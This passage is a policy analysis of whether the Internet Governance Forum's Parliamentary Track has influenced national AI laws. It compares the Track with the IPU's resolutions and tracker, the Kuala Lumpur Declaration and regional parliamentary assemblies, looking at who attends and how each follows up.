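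UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 194 member states have endorsed, appears less often. Members of Ecuador's parliament drew on it in September 2025 when they discussed their AI bill with a UNESCO representative present. Saudi Arabia's Shura Council approved rules for an AI ethics centre based on the Recommendation.

Drafters have clear reasons to prefer these texts. The EU Act has definitions, risk categories and penalties that they can copy or cut down, and the Recommendation comes with tools for assessing how ready a country is. The track's output documents have nothing comparable. Some members dislike this borrowing. Lekhotsa Mafatle of Lesotho complained at the Riyadh forum that laws arrive "pre-modeled from Western countries" and do not suit Africa, and speakers in Montevideo warned Latin American parliaments against importing rules that are expensive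 to follow.

A legislator might first hear about the EU AI Act or UNESCO's Recommendation through the track, since Brando Benifei explained the Act at the 2025 forum and UNESCO presented its Recommendation in Montevideo. The legislator would then credit Brussels or UNESCO, and the record would not show the track's part. This may well have happened somewhere, but the EU Act is so widely known that most people drafting an AI bill would have found it without the track.

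As with the regional networks, it is hard to separate the track's influence from that of other meetings the same people attend. In July 2025, less than three weeks after the forum in Norway, Saber, Goñi and Neema Lugangira, APNIG's first chair, all spoke at a meeting in Geneva that the IPU held with the UN's telecommunications agency.

The IPU's tracker records what parliaments did, but only sometimes why. It lists several interparliamentary events, including a BRICS meeting in Brazil, a Mediterranean and Gulf forum in Marrakech and the Kuala Lumpur conference of November 2025, without tying any to a particular bill. It omits the track's own summits. Argentina's entry includes the round tables but not the AI summit that the Chamber had hosted two months earlier. Uruguay's entry, which the IPU updated in April 2026, includes a March meeting with technology companies and US officials but not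 the Montevideo summit of the same month. A parliament that doesn't report a summit held in its own building is unlikely to report that a conversation there led to a bill.

However, the tracker contains little evidence that the networks have influenced parliaments' work on AI. Ghana, The Gambia and Sierra Leone have all supplied leading participants in WAPNIG, and none has an entry. Their parliaments may have acted on AI without telling the IPU, but there is no sign yet of a group of West African AI bills that could be attributed to the network.

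Parliaments' own papers would be better evidence than the tracker, because a delegation's trip report, a question to a minister or a bill's explanatory note might mention the track directly. Peru's Congress, for example, authorised a member's trip to Montevideo and may have a report on it. Most of these papers would be in national archives, and many would be in Arabic, French or Spanish, so English-language sources could have missed a link.

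### Where the tracker came from

The tracker may be a result of the Parliamentary Track. In clause 6b of the IGF output document of 18 December 2024, members asked the IPU for a report on parliaments' AI work. The IPU compiled the first data for the tracker two months later, and its staff presented the tracker to members at the 2025 forum, which partly met their request.

But members had asked for a report to a single meeting, not a public record with monthly updates. The IPU also had its own reason to start one, since it had adopted the AI resolution only in October 2024 and would want to know what parliaments did with it. Andy Richardson, who chaired the closing session on the 2024 document, is also the IPU contact for parliaments that want to join the tracker. Since staff draft these documents, clause 6b could have described work the IPU already had in mind. The IPU does not mention the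 request in its introduction to the tracker.

The track probably gave the IPU some encouragement to build the tracker and an audience for it, but no evidence shows that the IPU built it only because of the track. The joint progress report that members requested in clause 8, due at the 2025 forum, has not been found. At that forum, Saber asked for an AI policy "radar" showing legislators what every country had in place or in progress, after the moderator had described the tracker at the start of the same session.

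## The case that it is weak, and how other bodies compare

A sceptic would expect to find no AI law that clearly began at the Parliamentary Track. Members volunteer to attend, spend two days on several subjects, agree a non-binding text, and go home to colleagues who had no part in writing it. Even members who return convinced have no mandate, deadline or draft bill. If the sceptic is right, the track's design is at fault, and more years of meetings won't fix it.

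Some of the criticism comes from participants. At the 2023 forum in Kyoto, one urged legislators not to turn their participation into a holiday or "jamboree", and to share what they learned with the leaders of their national assemblies. The source, Digital Watch's *Resilient and Responsible AI* (2023), is a machine-made summary that does not name the speaker. The warning is about how legislators use the meetings, and the speaker evidently thought proper reports could make the meetings worthwhile. Another participant at the same session had just learned of several African initiatives and wanted a directory of them for all parliamentarians.

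Other criticism comes from supporters of the IGF and concerns the forum as a whole. One speaker in Kyoto wanted a way to hold countries and other participants to account within the forum. In 2025 the network of 177 national, regional and youth IGFs called for mechanisms to monitor what happens to the forum's outcomes, according to IGF (2025).

### Nothing obliges a parliament to act

No parliament has to report on what it does with an output document, and the record of what members agreed is inconsistent. The IGF summary of the 2025 forum prints a shorter version of the output document than the one published separately. The shorter version omits the requests on climate commitments and on researchers' access to generative AI systems, as well as the preamble's line about each parliament's own legal and cultural framework. It is probably the draft from before members sent in their additions.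 A parliamentary clerk who relied on the summary would miss some of the clauses on AI.

The track cannot order a national parliament to pass a law, but no international meeting of legislators can, and few parliaments would send anyone to a meeting that tried. Voluntary texts can still be widely used. UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics is not binding, yet the Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) says that over 80 countries have used the assessment method that goes with it. UNESCO gives governments a procedure to follow and helps them complete it. The track gives parliaments a list of requests, and nobody is responsible for checking later what parliaments did with them. That is a more serious weakness than the lack of legal force, and the organisers could correct it without any change to the IGF's mandate.

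### Who attends

Close to 120 parliamentarians and parliamentary staff from more than 30 countries took part in the track at Lillestrøm in June 2025, along with representatives of the European and Pan-African Parliaments. The IPU counts 189 national parliaments with nearly 45,000 members, so about one parliament in six was represented. The group was also a small part of the forum, which had 3,435 on-site participants and gave the track six of its 262 sessions.

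The regional meetings reach other legislators, though their organisers count attendance in different ways.

| Meeting | Reported attendance | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lilongwe, July 2022 | 30 parliamentarians | 20 |
| Buenos Aires, June 2024 | 30 parliamentarians | 8 |
| Abuja, May 2025 | 25 members and advisers | 9 or 10 |
| Dar es Salaam, May 2025 | Over 20 members | 16 |
| Lillestrøm, June 2025 (global) | Close to 120 members and staff | More than 30 |
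| Montevideo, March 2026 | More than 90, including guests | 9 |
| Freetown, May 2026 | 25 or more members and representatives | 8 or more |

These figures can't be added together, because the same people and countries appear at several meetings, but they do show how uneven the coverage is. Africa and Latin America have regular events with known attendance, while the IGF's account of the 2025 track doesn't list countries, so it doesn't show how many members came from Asia, the Gulf or the Caribbean.

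Parliamentarians also attend out of personal interest. For the 2025 programme, the IGF invited them to express interest in taking part. This brings in people who care about digital policy, but many of them would have worked on it anyway, and they may be a minority in their own parliaments.

Defenders can fairly answer that attendees' positions matter more than their number. One committee chair can do more for an AI bill than ten members with no say over the agenda, and the West African network does include committee chairs. But supporting this argument requires knowing who attended, which a combined total of members and staff does not show.

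### Members leave, and AI shares the programme

Elections and committee changes erode what the track builds. ITU's *Parliamentary Dialogue on Digital Governance* (2026), the programme of a July meeting in Geneva, lists Neema Lugangira, the first chair of the African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance, as a former member of Tanzania's parliament. Lugangira now leads an organisation called Women Political Leaders and still speaks on digital governance, so the knowledge is still being used, but a former member can't introduce a bill or question a minister.

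The track's two days also have to cover subjects other than AI. A member who came to Lillestrøm for help with rules on AI in hiring, or on the most capable models, would have found little among the sessions on disinformation and online harms.

This objection is weaker than it first looks, because many of the AI measures that parliaments are considering deal with these harms, as Uruguay's two narrow bills on deepfakes do. The organisers can also evidently make room for AI when they choose to, since the Buenos Aires summit was entirely about it and the IPU ran a separate session on AI regulation at Lillestrøm.

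### Training from technology companies

Google's AI Sprinters course has reached the global forum as well as the African one. According to IGF's *Foundations of AI & Cloud Policy for Parliamentarians and Public Officials* (2025), Google and the IPU partnered on a workshop there that year with support from the IGF Secretariat. The "AI Sprinter" workshop in Freetown in May 2026 was very probably part of the same programme, since it had almost the same name and also covered AI and cloud computing. The meeting's communique does not name the workshop's organiser.

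No public criticism of the Freetown workshop has come to light, but Google has a clear conflict of interest. It sells cloud services and would have to comply with many of the laws that these legislators might write. The IPU had a part in the 2025 workshop, so the same concern applies to a body with far more standing among parliaments than the track.

The members in Freetown do not seem to have taken the company's interests as their own. According to the communique's account of the workshop, WAPNIG members agreed that Africa must invest in its own data infrastructure to reduce its dependence on Western platforms, which a company that sells cloud computing is unlikely to have wanted.

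### The IPU's resolutions and guidelines

The IPU is the natural comparison because its members are parliaments. Delegations from its 184 members vote on its resolutions at assemblies. Its October 2024 resolution on AI, democracy, human rights and the rule of law took about a year to prepare. A document published by Folketinget, Denmark's parliament, traces it to a debate among delegates in Angola in October 2023. The assembly in Geneva adopted it unanimously. Participants in the track, by contrast, had a few hours to read their 2025 draft.

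The longer process did not produce a binding text or a model bill. According to IPU (2025), members called for parliamentary oversight, international cooperation, protection against algorithmic discrimination, and regulatory frameworks that balance innovation with safeguards. Much of this would fit in the track's output documents.

The IPU has gone further than the track on follow-up. Its statutes oblige member parliaments to submit its resolutions at home, in whatever form suits them, and to tell the IPU Secretariat what steps they have taken. It also keeps the tracker of parliamentary work on AI. In April 2026 one of its standing committees returned to the subject in Istanbul with a motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), asking parliaments to name members and staff to take part in exchanges on AI policy and stay in regular contact with the Secretariat.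 That request gives the IPU named contacts, which the track's 2025 document does not provide.

The IPU's *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* are often mentioned alongside the resolution, but they cover how parliaments use AI in their own work, such as legislative research and administration, and recommend a gradual, well-planned approach. There is some evidence that this side of the IPU's work has an effect. At an IPU webinar in May 2026, Annelie Lotriet, deputy speaker of South Africa's National Assembly, described efforts there to apply a related IPU framework for judging how ready a parliament is to use AI. Her account links a named IPU text to a change in a parliament, which is better evidence than the track has for its influence on any AI law. But the change is to how the parliament runs, and following the guidelines doesn't require a parliament to regulate AI companies.

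### The event on extreme risks

The largest difference in content is that the track's documents leave out the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. The IPU adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons and AI in March 2024, and its overview page, *Artificial intelligence*, lists "potential extinction-level events" among the risks that legislators should address. It has since published an issue brief on what parliaments can do about extreme risks.

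The IPU's 2026 webinar on the same subject covered four risks: cyberattacks, including threats to nuclear command and control; help for non-experts who want to build biological or chemical weapons; manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy; and the loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. The IPU argued that society should decide how much risk is acceptable, so elected representatives should take part in that decision. One speaker, US House member Lori Trahan, was already co-sponsoring a bill on oversight of advanced AI, so that bill can't be credited to the webinar.

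The IGF was one of the event's partners, so its Secretariat helps bring extreme risks to legislators' attention. However, members at the Parliamentary Track have not included those risks in an output document.

### Kuala Lumpur

In November 2025 the IPU, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA), the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and Malaysia's parliament held a three-day conference in Kuala Lumpur about parliaments and AI. According to the conference's declaration, which Kenya's report reprints, more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries attended. That is about twice as many countries as at the track in Lillestrøm.

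Fewer legislators attended than some later accounts suggest. ITU refers to "more than 200 parliamentarians" without mentioning staff, but IPU (2025) counts some 200 members, staff and experts combined. Kenya sent two members and two officials. The Legislative Assembly of Tonga sent a deputy clerk and an ICT officer, but no members.

Participants went well beyond the track's documents. They called on governments and companies to agree quickly on safety measures and on "red lines" (uses or capabilities of AI that nobody should permit). In the session on international cooperation, they noted broad agreement on banning autonomous weapons, unrestricted biometric surveillance, deepfake impersonation, and AI designed to exploit human vulnerabilities. They also worried that few governments have plans for a large AI emergency.

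The 13 recommendations to parliaments are more cautious, and none is for a law that would enforce a red line. Most are about readiness, training, expertise and oversight bodies. The two closest to legislation are Recommendation 2, to bring political parties together on rules for AI in political life, and Recommendation 7, to check whether existing laws on privacy, discrimination and cybersecurity need strengthening.

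In a formal report to the Speaker dated February 2026, Kenya's delegation described the conference's eleven sessions, reprinted the declaration and asked both Houses to carry out the recommendations. The speaker in Kyoto had wanted legislators to do this after international meetings. The report also shows how an international text can enter a parliament's records, where a committee could later cite it. But it is not evidence of a new law. Kenya's Senate began debating its AI bill in the same month, so the report can hardly have prompted the bill. In the contribution recorded in the report, the delegation's leader, Senator Enoch Wambua, spoke mostly about how AI could help parliament itself, for example by summarising committee reports, though he also warned that legislation was falling behind the technology.

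Unlike the track's 2025 document, the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* sets a timetable. It calls on all parliaments to provide a progress update by 1 June 2026 and on the organisers to publish a status report by 1 August. No such report has come to light, although one may exist. Neither IPU (2026) nor CPA's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) mentions the updates in its account of the organisers' meetings in Geneva that July. UNDP's *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 October, covers similar topics, including how parliaments are beginning to act on AI and what support they need, but UNDP presents it as a guidance note rather than as the status report.

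Other follow-up began slowly. IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* describes a one-hour webinar in May 2026 as the "first substantive opportunity" for parliaments to exchange experience since the declaration, nearly six months earlier. The origins of the webinar's two main examples predate Kuala Lumpur. Ireland's parliament had created its AI committee in November 2024, according to IPU's *Contrôle parlementaire en matière d'IA* (2026), and a South African committee was following a national policy process that went back several years. South Africa's government had published a draft AI policy early in 2026 and withdrew it after members of the public pointed out, among other things, that AI had written parts of it. Legislators could learn a good deal from both cases, but neither is evidence that the declaration changed anything.

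By July, Romania had proposed a parliamentary committee on AI, the kind of body that Recommendation 6 calls for. The IPU reports the proposal but does not credit the declaration for it. The link between the declaration and the proposal is no stronger than the links that the track's supporters suggest and sceptics reject.

### Regional assemblies

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly has the strongest claim to have influenced binding rules. It consists of delegations from the parliaments of 46 states, and in October 2020 it called for a legally binding instrument on AI. The Council of Europe opened such a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, and in many countries parliament must vote on the finished text before the state can ratify it.

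Even here the assembly's role is uncertain. Government ministers adopt the Council of Europe's treaties, and they had already set up a committee in 2019 to study whether an AI treaty was feasible, so the assembly added parliamentary support to a project that governments had begun.

Other assemblies resemble the track more closely. The Mercosur Parliament cannot legislate for its member states, and its human rights guidelines for national AI laws are advice that national parliaments may ignore. The BRICS Parliamentary Forum and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Mediterranean also rely on declarations and recommendations.

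Some assemblies have narrower aims. At the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's winter meeting in Vienna in February 2026, Onori (2026) told members that AI makes election interference harder to detect and counter. The same month, the UN's counter-terrorism office and the Philippine House of Representatives opened a course in Manila on legislation against terrorist uses of AI. At the course, IPA CIS (2026), the assembly of a group of post-Soviet states, presented its work on AI regulation. That assembly has long written model laws that its members' parliaments can copy or adapt. The African network's planned model law would serve the same purpose.

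### Whether formal membership makes a difference

The main bodies differ more in who belongs to them and how they follow up than in any known effect on AI law.

| Body | Who takes part | Who adopts its texts | Main requests on AI | Follow-up | AI law traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Track | Interested members and staff | Participants, with staff judging consensus | A UN framework (2024); platform rules and content labels (2025) | Voluntary; no joint progress report found | None |
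| IPU | Delegations from 184 member parliaments | The assembly | Safeguards, oversight, cooperation | Duty to report, tracker, webinars | None found |
| Kuala Lumpur conference | Members and staff from 65 countries | Participants | Red lines, readiness, review of existing laws | Deadlines in June and August 2026; no status report found | None found |
| Council of Europe assembly | Delegations from 46 states' parliaments | The assembly; ministers adopt treaties | Binding rules | Ministers reply to its recommendations | A treaty, with an unclear share of the credit |

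Formal membership probably helps create a written record. When a parliament sends an official delegation with clerks, someone is likely to write a report, as Kenya's example shows. But a parliament could treat the track the same way.

Reporting duties seem less effective than a sceptic of the track might expect. The IPU has one, and the Kuala Lumpur participants set dates, but neither text is known to have led to an AI law. Parliaments do answer detailed questions when somebody collects the replies. The IPU's *World e-Parliament Report 2026* uses data from 118 parliaments and chambers in 89 countries, according to its AI overview page. The track could collect replies in the same way, since the IPU already helps to run the track.

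The EU's AI Act suggests that having text to adapt matters more for national lawmaking than membership or reporting. Countries outside the EU have borrowed from the Act despite having no seat in the European Parliament and no duty to report to the EU. The IPU's resolution and the Kuala Lumpur Declaration offer drafters hardly more text to adapt than the track does.

The track's influence on legislation is also hard to separate from the IPU's, because the same ideas and speakers turn up at both. People at the Kuala Lumpur conference cited the IGF as a model for bringing governments, companies and civil society together. Brando Benifei, who had explained the EU law at the 2025 forum, was on the programme of both the Geneva dialogue and the extreme-risks webinar in 2026.
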